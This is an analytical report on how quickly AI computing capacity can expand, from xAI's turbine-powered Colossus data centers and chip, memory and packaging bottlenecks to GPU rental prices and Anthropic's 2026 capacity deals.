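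Utilities had given xAI timelines that suggested a wait of years, according to Cleanview. To start sooner, xAI used mobile gas generators and then added turbines, as many as 35. In May 2025 the grid supplied 150 MW, while the computing hardware alone needed 278 MW, so the site still depended on its own generators. A second substation has since brought the grid supply to 300 MW, and xAI has moved much of the load to the grid and removed most of the turbines.

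Colossus 2 depends far more on its own power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the project from land clearing beside an existing warehouse on February 28, 2025, to a first cluster with 239 MW about eight months later. By June 15, 2026, less than 16 months after the start, the site had 946 MW for computing. SemiAnalysis had thought a gigawatt might follow three months after the first 200 MW, but it took about eight months.

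In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power. Its electricity came from turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, where Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. xAI had installed 19 of them, with a capacity of about 500 MW, between March and May. This is strong evidence that a company can add power at short notice, since 500 MW is enough for a large data center.

#### The permit and pollution disputes

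xAI saved time by running turbines before it had air permits. At Colossus 1 it later removed 20 of the 35 turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. In Southaven, Mississippi's environmental agency said that the turbines needed no permits for up to 12 months because they were on trailers and therefore mobile.

The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over the 27 turbines it then knew of. By October, there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The group says the plant could emit more than 5,000 US tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and more than 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, partly because the military uses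 xAI's models.

Judge Debra Brown refused, and on October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under the state's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She hadn't yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using the turbines while the case continues.

A fine might not deter xAI. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026), or about $45 million a year at one violation a day. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity at the two Colossus sites. Counting each of the 69 turbines separately would raise the maximum fine to about $3.1 billion a year, which would be a serious expense. An order to switch the turbines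 off would be worse, because xAI has told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

xAI can't replace them quickly either. In March 2026 it received permits for 41 permanent generators with about 1.2 GW, but these are late, and the state has let some of the temporary turbines run for another five months. In August the company said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). It has even started making turbine blades itself.

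#### What others could copy

Other companies could copy much of xAI's approach. They could reuse an industrial building, install cooling and power while the racks go in, and put the generators on a separate site with better access to gas. They could also use on-site power only until a grid connection arrives. They would need a suitable site and a willingness to spend heavily before their permits and grid connection are settled, but no rare equipment.

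xAI's use of mobile turbines is much harder to copy because so few are available. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, xAI's main rental partner, has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67% of Solaris's order book, leaving about 560 MW for all its other customers. In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and other companies can't rent any turbines it owns.

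The Southaven site was also unusual because it used to be a power plant and still has high-voltage lines. The legal shortcut may no longer be available either, at least in Mississippi, if Brown's reading of the rules holds.

One company can therefore add power much faster than the whole industry can. If a breakthrough led five AI companies to seek 500 MW each within three months, they would need 2.5 GW of mobile generators, more than Solaris's order book of about 1.7 GW. Other rental firms could supply some of it, but the companies would mostly be bidding against each other. Over a year, new engines and fuel cells would begin to add power.

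### Connections that the utility can interrupt

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, which lasts only a few hours, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data center with a flexible connection agrees to draw less power at peak times, so the utility can connect it before finishing all the upgrades that uninterrupted service would require.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand US grids could serve this way. They used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas with about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they assumed that the grid could meet any demand up to the highest summer and winter levels in those records. They then added a constant new load and cut it back whenever total demand would have passed that limit. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a set share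 of the energy it would otherwise use in a year:

| Energy given up per year | Equivalent time fully switched off | New load the grids could serve | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Data centers would rarely have to shut down completely. At the 0.25% level, the cuts would equal about 22 hours of full load a year, spread over about 85 hours, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load. Even this level leaves room for more than seven times the roughly 10 GW of data centers that SynMax expects to open in 2026.

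The estimate is an upper limit on what utilities could connect soon. Norris and colleagues looked at each area as a whole and left out local transmission limits, but the lines where a data center connects may be full even when the region has spare power. They also assumed that the grid can still serve its past peak, which is doubtful in PJM's region given its recent shortage of power plants. The spare capacity also shrinks as ordinary demand grows.

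In August 2025, PJM proposed that some new large users should have to accept power interruptions. Data-center companies objected, and PJM dropped the compulsory version. A cloud provider may have promised its customers uninterrupted service, and idle accelerators are expensive. But batteries can cover a two-hour cut, and a developer with on-site generators could run those instead, though air permits may limit how many hours a year the generators can run.

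Operators can also slow down the computing itself. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility to cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the urgent ones. The cluster was tiny by current standards, but Nvidia and Emerald AI planned a much larger test for 2026 at a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia.

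If utilities widely offered flexible connections, the speed-up could be large, since losing full power for a few dozen hours a year matters little compared with starting years earlier. But utilities would still need to write the contracts and install the controls and any equipment the site needs even for an interruptible connection. A new applicant probably couldn't get power this way within three months, and a year would be fast.

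### What on-site power adds to the price of an accelerator-hour

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with what an accelerator earns. The extra cost is

extra cost per accelerator-hour = cost of generators ÷ hours of use + fuel and maintenance − grid power no longer needed

The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 accelerators and 239 megawatts for computing, or 2.2 kilowatts per accelerator. Cooling and other losses raise this to about 3 kilowatts, using Epoch AI's default ratio for such sites. With a quarter more capacity as a reserve, each accelerator needs 3.75 kilowatts of generating capacity.

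Suppose generators cost $2,500 per kilowatt, including all their connections. This is deliberately high, since SpaceX would have paid only about $1,500 per kilowatt if its $2 billion purchase had covered all 1.3 GW in Southaven. At $2,500, the generators for one accelerator cost $9,375. Suppose also that fuel and maintenance cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and that grid power would have cost 8 cents.

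| Per accelerator-hour | Generators used for five years | Generators used for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Fuel and maintenance | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Grid power saved | −$0.24 | −$0.24 |
| Extra cost | $0.15 | $0.48 |

Interest at 10% would add about 5 cents in either case.

Anthropic's contract gives a rough range for the rental price of a GPU. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $1.7 million an hour. That works out to about $7.80 per GPU per hour if it covers only the roughly 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, or about $2.20 if it also covers all of the roughly 550,000 that Cleanview counts in Colossus 2. The true price is somewhere in between, because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 but shares Colossus 2 with others.

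Over five years, the extra cost of on-site power is therefore 2% to 7% of the value of an accelerator-hour, before interest. Even if the owner discards the generators after two years, the extra cost is at most 22%. If the accelerators would otherwise sit in a warehouse, the generators pay for themselves in a little over six months at the lowest rental price.

AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other buyer of generators. If generator prices doubled, the cost of an accelerator-hour would rise by about 21 cents over five years, less than a tenth of even the lowest rental price. Higher prices would barely discourage AI companies from buying, so until manufacturers can make more equipment, those prices will mainly determine whether it goes to a data center, a factory or a public utility.

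## Which input is scarcest, and what prices show

AI companies can afford to outbid most other buyers for generators, wafers and memory. How much more hardware they get for their money depends on which input is scarcest. Packaging was the main shortage at first, then memory and power, and by 2026 TSMC's N3 wafers were short too.

### How the shortage has moved

Processor dies, packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At any given time, though, one of them has usually limited production more than the others.

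Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were then using nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its advanced chip packaging. As TSMC added packaging lines during 2025, memory became the tighter limit. By the second half of the year, the four were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

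American chip designers got some of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because new US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to China in December 2024 alone. The whole world market averaged about $1.5 billion a month that year, so Chinese customers were probably stockpiling before the controls took effect. Afterward, memory that would have gone to China could go to American designers, but this was a one-time gain.

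Power was also holding companies back in 2025. Late that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that he lacked finished buildings close to power and had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. This is first-hand evidence that more chips wouldn't have helped Microsoft at that moment. It doesn't show that power was the limit for the whole industry, since another company may have had an empty data center and no chips to put in it.

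By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered N3 wafers and memory more serious constraints than packaging. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main accelerators to N3 at about the same time, and the server processors and networking chips used alongside them also needed N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year.

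Others rank the shortages differently. In May 2026 Epoch AI still expected wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years and the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. As noted earlier, people close to TSMC also disagreed about how far the packaging shortage had eased.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the inputs limit output at similar levels, since TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it can make. Suppose there are enough wafers for 100 accelerators, memory for 102, packaging for 105 and power for 108. Then 10% more wafers would raise output by only 2%, because memory would then run out. Raising output by 10% would take more of all four inputs.

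In November 2026, finished hardware was again sitting idle. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, said several server makers were cutting prices and offering faster delivery to clear their stocks of GPU servers. Either a lack of powered buildings or weaker demand could explain the unsold servers.

### How much AI companies can take from other buyers

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for over 90% of the world supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but about 12% of advanced logic dies. It multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip, and added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then divided the total for each input by world supply, counting the input in the period when manufacturers would have used it for chips that shipped in 2025. Because many of these figures are uncertain, Epoch AI repeated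 the calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reported the median.

The packaging share depends on how much capacity TSMC had. Epoch AI assumed 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, while TrendForce's figure was 75,000 to 80,000. Using TrendForce's figure would raise the estimated supply by about 5% and lower a 90% share to about 85%. Epoch AI later put the share at 80–85% after packaging constraints eased.

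A high share means that AI companies can gain little by outbidding other buyers. If they took every unit that others use, their own supply would grow by

largest possible gain = (1 − AI share) ÷ AI share

| Input | AI share | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | over 90% | under 11% |
| HBM, 2025 | over 90% | under 11% |
| Advanced logic dies, 2025 | about 12% | about 730% |
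| N3 wafers, 2026 (forecast) | just under 60% | about 70% |
| N3 wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 16% |

In 2025, AI companies could in principle have obtained several times as many logic dies from existing capacity, but getting much more packaging or HBM required new capacity. The move to N3 removes most of that room to increase the supply of logic dies. In Chiam and colleagues' model, the source of the two forecasts, by 2027 AI takes nearly all the N3 wafers that phones and PCs would otherwise use. Some phone makers had planned to move to N2 anyway.

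The rise from 12% to 86% overstates the change, because the two figures measure different things. The 2025 figure counts only accelerators from four designers, as a share of all 3- to 5-nanometer production. The N3 forecasts exclude the 5-nanometer lines and include the server processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators. Still, AI companies would have far fewer wafers to take from other customers after a breakthrough in 2027 than after one in 2025.

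AI can take more memory from other uses than the table suggests, because manufacturers can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. AI chip companies also compete with each other for HBM. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025, so a rival with a better idea would mostly have to take memory from Nvidia.

AI's high share of an input's sales doesn't prove that the input is scarce. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI's share of HBM sales would be high even if half the memory plants stood idle. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers have sold out and customers have offered to pay for new production lines.

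### What an H100 costs to rent

If AI companies are short of computing power, they should be willing to pay more for chips that are already running. Nvidia's H100, which cloud companies have rented out since 2023, has the longest price record of any recent accelerator.

SemiAnalysis compiles its index of one-year H100 contract prices by surveying more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers each month and taking the middle half of the prices they report (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). It checks these against actual deals, including some that it arranges itself. It also publishes a composite that combines contract prices with those on cloud companies' websites and rental marketplaces. The values below come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

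| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
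| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | – |

The contract price of an H100 fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, then rose 38% in five months. By March 2026, it was back to its level of almost two years earlier.

Short-term prices fell even further in the first two years. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, reported that renting an H100 cost $8 an hour in 2023 and that seven resale markets offered one for under $2 by October 2024. Prices fell while packaging was the main bottleneck, so a shortage in the factories doesn't always raise rents. Rents depend on all the computing power in operation, and in 2024 planned deliveries were adding to it faster than demand for H100s was growing.

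The composite barely moved in early 2026, even as contracts became much more expensive. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies usually fix their short-term price and change it only occasionally, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price goes up. By March, short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

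The figures for late 2026 come from other indexes, whose levels aren't comparable with SemiAnalysis's. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used data from the price tracker Ornn and found that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory.

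The market weakened in November. NOWnews reported that Ornn's short-term price for the B200 fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24. One executive said some multi-year contracts for Nvidia's most advanced chips had become 30% to 40% cheaper within weeks. Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless, had just agreed to three- to five-year contracts for two Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than October's average. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Most deals are private, so these accounts cover only a small part of the market, but they are reason to doubt that every accelerator still had customers waiting.

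### Why old chips became more expensive

An old accelerator normally loses value when a better one comes out, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply on the new chip. The most they should pay for the old one is

highest rent for the old chip = rent for the new chip × (work done by the old chip ÷ work done by the new chip)

Suppose a new chip rents for $4.50 an hour and does three times as much work as an H100. Nobody should then pay more than $1.50 an hour for an H100. If customers are paying $2.35, either they can't get the new chip at $4.50 or it doesn't do three times as much of their kind of work.

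H100 rents rose because there weren't enough new chips to pull them down. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected rents to drop as Nvidia shipped more Blackwells. In November 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips hold their value, and "up to" could describe a single contract. But in Ornn's data, which doesn't rely on Nvidia's statements, even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive during 2026.

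Higher server prices, as well as demand, pushed up rents. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 server makers had raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. The higher prices kept new capacity off the rental market and made old machines more expensive to replace. Both effects push up rents even if demand stays the same.

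*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) contrasts rising GPU rents with falling prices for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI services charge for. Kress said token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May. At a 60% lower price, a GPU has to produce 2.5 times as many tokens an hour to earn the same amount (1 ÷ 0.4). Better software and smaller models can make that possible, and customers use more tokens when they are cheaper. Falling token prices therefore don't prove that computing power has become plentiful.

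### Why rising prices and output don't reveal the elasticity

Nvidia's data-center revenue was 110% higher in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier, and rental prices for its chips had also risen. Much of the growth in output was already planned, so dividing it by the rise in price wouldn't give the elasticity of supply.

Suppose a breakthrough raises the price of accelerators by 40%, and suppliers deliver about 4% more than they had planned. The elasticity of supply is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. Someone who sees only that total deliveries grew 150% over the year, from 100 units to 250, might calculate an elasticity of 3.75 by including growth that suppliers had already planned.

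To get the right answer, they would need to know that suppliers had planned to deliver 240 units. If the plan had been 230, the elasticity would be about 0.22, and if it had been 250, it would be zero. A 4% error in estimating the plan can therefore double the estimated elasticity or reduce it to zero. Suppliers seldom publish their plans that precisely.

The price change is uncertain too. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for an H100 rose by 38%, while its composite price fell by 1%. Using the composite to calculate the elasticity would give a negative result for any increase in output.

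Economists usually deal with the first problem by looking for an event that changes demand but not supply. Then any change in output beyond the plan is a response to the price. The release of ChatGPT doesn't qualify, because it coincided with the arrival of the H100.

The US export rule of November 2026 affected supply to American customers instead. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rule made Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers look for American ones, and that the rent on a B300, one of Nvidia's newer GPUs, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. An event like this can show how demand responds to price, because rents must fall until customers take the extra capacity, but not how many more chips TSMC would make at a higher price.

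TSMC's sales forecasts allow a rough check on how much supply responds to price. The company's guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026 was about 20% above what its January forecast had implied. Dividing that by the 35% rise in H100 rents gives 0.57, and dividing it by the 120% rise for the B200 gives 0.17. Both are below 1, which is consistent with inelastic supply over a year. They aren't proper estimates of elasticity, though, because they compare one supplier's revenue, an imperfect measure of its output, with rents on finished chips.

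Nvidia's profits also suggest that money isn't limiting supply. Its gross margin was about 75% in the same quarter, so it could pay considerably more for wafers or memory and still profit on each accelerator. If suppliers could deliver much more within months at a moderately higher price, Nvidia would probably already have bought the extra supply.

Better price data are coming. S&P Global Energy announced daily rental prices for four Nvidia GPUs in the United States, with a weekly market report starting in December 2026. The prices cover publicly available short-term services, but most rentals by value happen under private contracts. Even perfect price data would not show what suppliers had originally planned.

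### The chip shortage of 2020–22

Demand shifted unexpectedly across the chip industry during the pandemic. Carmakers cut their chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a long slump, while people working from home bought more computers. By the time car sales recovered later that year, electronics companies had taken much of the manufacturing capacity.

The US Commerce Department surveyed chip makers and their customers and published the results in January 2022. The median customer's demand was 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Customers' median inventory had dropped from 40 days' supply to less than five, and most of the fabs surveyed were running at 90% of capacity or more.

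Output rose at first because the industry had been through a downturn in 2019 and manufacturers could run existing fabs harder. Worldwide chip sales grew by about 26% in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, though part of that came from higher prices. Once the fabs were full, manufacturers had to wait for new tools and buildings before they could increase output much further.

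New fabs mostly came too late to ease the shortage. TSMC announced its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021, during the shortage, and began volume production there about three years later. By then, much of the industry had gone from shortage to glut. Sales of phones and PCs weakened in 2022, and customers who had ordered extra chips as a precaution had too many. In November 2022 the memory maker Micron said it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and its revenue fell by about half in its 2023 financial year.

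The chip shortage that hit carmakers supports the claim that chip supply can't expand much within a year once fabs are full. It also shows that how much supply grows in the first year depends on how much spare capacity there is when demand rises, and N3 lines had almost none in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because many of the chips carmakers lacked came from old production lines, which manufacturers had little reason to expand, whereas TSMC was already expanding N3 as fast as it thought prudent.

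### Growth to 2030

The second International AI Safety Report judges that limits on chips and power are unlikely to stop the growth of AI training before 2030. Suppliers and their customers can mostly plan for this growth, so the judgement can hold even if they can add very little capacity beyond what they planned after a surprise.

Suppose the computing power that suppliers add each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024. Quarterly additions at the end of 2030 would then be about 39 times (2.5⁴) as large as at the end of 2026. If an unexpected breakthrough let suppliers deliver 10% more than planned throughout that period, the end-of-2030 figure would be about 43 times instead, which would put suppliers only about 38 days ahead of their planned growth.

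Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's did, and that power would limit it more than the supply of chips. In 2026 wafers and memory have often been a tighter limit than power, but the forecast could still be right, because fabs and memory plants started now can open before 2030.

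Data centers would also have to be built fast enough to house the chips. S&P Global's research arm, 451 Research, estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-center capacity by the end of 2030 just for the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship. If the United States kept opening about 10 gigawatts a year, as SynMax expects for 2026, it would add about 40 gigawatts in four years. Other countries would have to build the rest, or the United States would have to build faster.

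Manufacturers remember the last glut, and if the fall in rents in November 2026 continued, they might also postpone fabs and memory plants they now expect to open around 2029. Computing power would then grow more slowly than planned. In the meantime, a developer with a new technique would find more machines available to rent.

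## Moving existing hardware to a new use

A developer with a new technique can start at once if it takes machines away from other work. The argument's third premise is that reassigning existing hardware, or getting more work out of it, can't make up for the chips that suppliers can't deliver in time. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to try to cover a shortfall this way because demand for its products grew much faster than it had planned.

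### Supply to one company and supply to the world

World supply barely responds to price within a few months, but one company can still get more hardware by outbidding others. How much more depends on the company's share of the market:

elasticity of supply to one company = (world elasticity + others' share × others' response) ÷ company's share

The others' response is the percentage by which other buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and a company uses 10 of them. If the price rises by 10%, suppliers deliver 1 extra unit and the other buyers give up 3% of their 90 units, or 2.7. The company can then use 3.7 more units, or 37% more than before. The elasticity of supply is therefore 3.7 for the company, compared with 0.1 for the world.

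Other buyers can give up machines only if they aren't tied to contracts and don't need the machines themselves. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialised GPU cloud they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had taken everything. A company in a hurry may therefore have to make a large deal with a single owner or reassign its own machines.

### What developers use their compute for

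Developers use compute to serve customers, to train the models they release and to do research. Research includes testing new ideas at small scale, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares. These estimates have wide error ranges, and MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, but final runs were a minority of the spending in all three cases.

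OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and running finished models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share went to R&D.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus of October 2026 gives more recent figures. The compute shares below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which had to estimate some of them.

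| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

If Anthropic's final training runs took a tenth of its R&D compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, they would use about 7% of its total compute. At MiniMax's ratio, they would use about 15%.

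### Doubling a training run without new chips

Suppose a developer has a million accelerators and uses 100,000 of them for its main training run. If it moves another 100,000 from other work, the run gets twice the compute in the same number of days. For this one run, that is the same gain as nine months of new chips would bring at the industry's recent growth rate.

The gain is larger when the run is small to begin with:

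new size of the run ÷ old size = (old share + share moved) ÷ old share

A run that used 5% of a company's compute would triple in size if it got another 10% of the company's compute. But each further doubling takes twice as much compute from the company's other work as the one before. After three doublings, a run that started at 10% of the company's compute uses 80%.

With Anthropic's split, taking a tenth of all compute from customers would cut serving capacity by about 37%. In the first half of 2026, that tenth cost about $0.9 billion, and using it to serve customers would have brought in about $6 billion at Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of serving costs. Taking it from research instead would cut all R&D outside the main training run by about 18%. Revenue wouldn't suffer at first, but developers use that research to find the next technique and to check that the current one works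 before using it in a full training run. Cutting research too deeply could therefore delay the idea they want to exploit.

A chip that moves from experiments to a final training run probably does more calculations than before, so part of the loss is smaller than it looks. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during research than during a final training run, because experiments fail, need debugging or wait for one another.

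A large run also needs compatible chips with fast connections between them, while the chips a company uses for experiments may be scattered across several sites. Internal budgets can be an obstacle too. A comment in the newsletter ChinaTalk disputes that research and customer service compete so directly, because each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. The comment is informal, and managers can change a budget if an idea is important enough. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

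### Getting more out of the same machines

A chip that runs all day may still do only a fraction of the arithmetic it could, because it often waits for data. Model FLOP utilization is the share of the chip's peak rate that goes into the model's own calculations. For ordinary training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. These are assumptions for a cost estimate, not measurements, but they suggest a lot of room for improvement. Raising utilization from 25% to 35% would yield 40% more compute. Engineers would have to rewrite and test software to achieve this, and there is little public evidence on how long that takes.

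Using fewer bits for each number also speeds up the arithmetic. The peak rates in Denain and Wu's calculations are 53% higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones. The real gain is usually smaller, since faster arithmetic doesn't help while a chip is waiting for data. A developer can normally make this change at the start of its next training run, after checking that the model doesn't get worse. A developer that already trains with 8-bit numbers, as MiniMax did for its M2 model, can't make the same gain again.

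Serving models more efficiently can also free a lot of hardware. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost them about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. Lower prices account for part of the drop, but Anthropic also said it had preserved its margins, so its own costs per task probably fell by a similar percentage. If each task takes 40% less compute, the same machines can do 67% more tasks. If all of Anthropic's serving improved that much and usage stayed the same, about 11% of the company's compute would be freed, enough to double the training run in the example. But usage would rise, because Anthropic had more demand than it could serve.

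Keeping old chips in service takes no time, but they make up little of the supply. If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide only about 6% of it (1 ÷ 2.5³). Chips that are one or two years old provide far more, but their owners would have kept them in service anyway.

A company can also look for other types of machine. Anthropic can use Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It said the software that assigns work to these chips took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Moving one model to one new chip should be quicker than building a system for the whole company. Still, a developer that has only used Nvidia GPUs probably couldn't move its main work to TPUs within a three-month head start.

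Developers pursue most of these savings whether or not they have a new idea, so a saving makes up for missing chips only if the idea leads a developer to make that saving earlier than it otherwise would have.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x" (VentureBeat). The 80x was the annualized growth of revenue and usage in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). At that rate demand grew about threefold in the quarter, compared with about 1.8-fold under the plan, so it ended the quarter nearly 70% above the planned level.

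Anthropic first rationed use by lowering the peak-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for Pro and Max subscribers.

On May 6, Anthropic announced it would rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's first Memphis data center. The same day, it ended the peak-hour reductions, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans and raised the limits for developers who build on its Opus models. It attributed these changes to the SpaceX agreement and its other recent deals. The new limits took effect immediately, so some of the capacity behind them had probably already arrived under those other deals.

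The roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 include H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each GPU at Colossus 1 counted as only one H100, the deal added 18% to that amount. SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so it gave up more than a third of that amount.

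All of this hardware already existed. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2". SpaceX had started building Colossus 2 for its own use more than a year before, and this freed machines for a competitor.

Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX through October. The table combines details from the prospectus, a list of deals that Anthropic published in May (as relayed by Claw Times), and a lease described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

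| Supplier | Size of agreement | When capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including Colossus 1 | up to $120.5 billion | from 2026, with full capacity expected in December |
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | contract starts in November 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | from 2027 |
| AMD | over $20 billion | from 2027 |
| TeraWulf | about 401 MW | 2027 and 2028 |

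Most of these commitments couldn't help with the shortage of early 2026. The Amazon capacity due by December may be largely new, but data centers take so long to build that Amazon must have started most of it before the surge. Anthropic's orders can still affect how much capacity its suppliers build for 2027 and later. Anthropic's compute commitments came to about $895 billion by November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

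Anthropic paid more to get machines sooner. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, nearly as much as the $5.6 billion it had spent on all compute in the second. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The higher cost was one of the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

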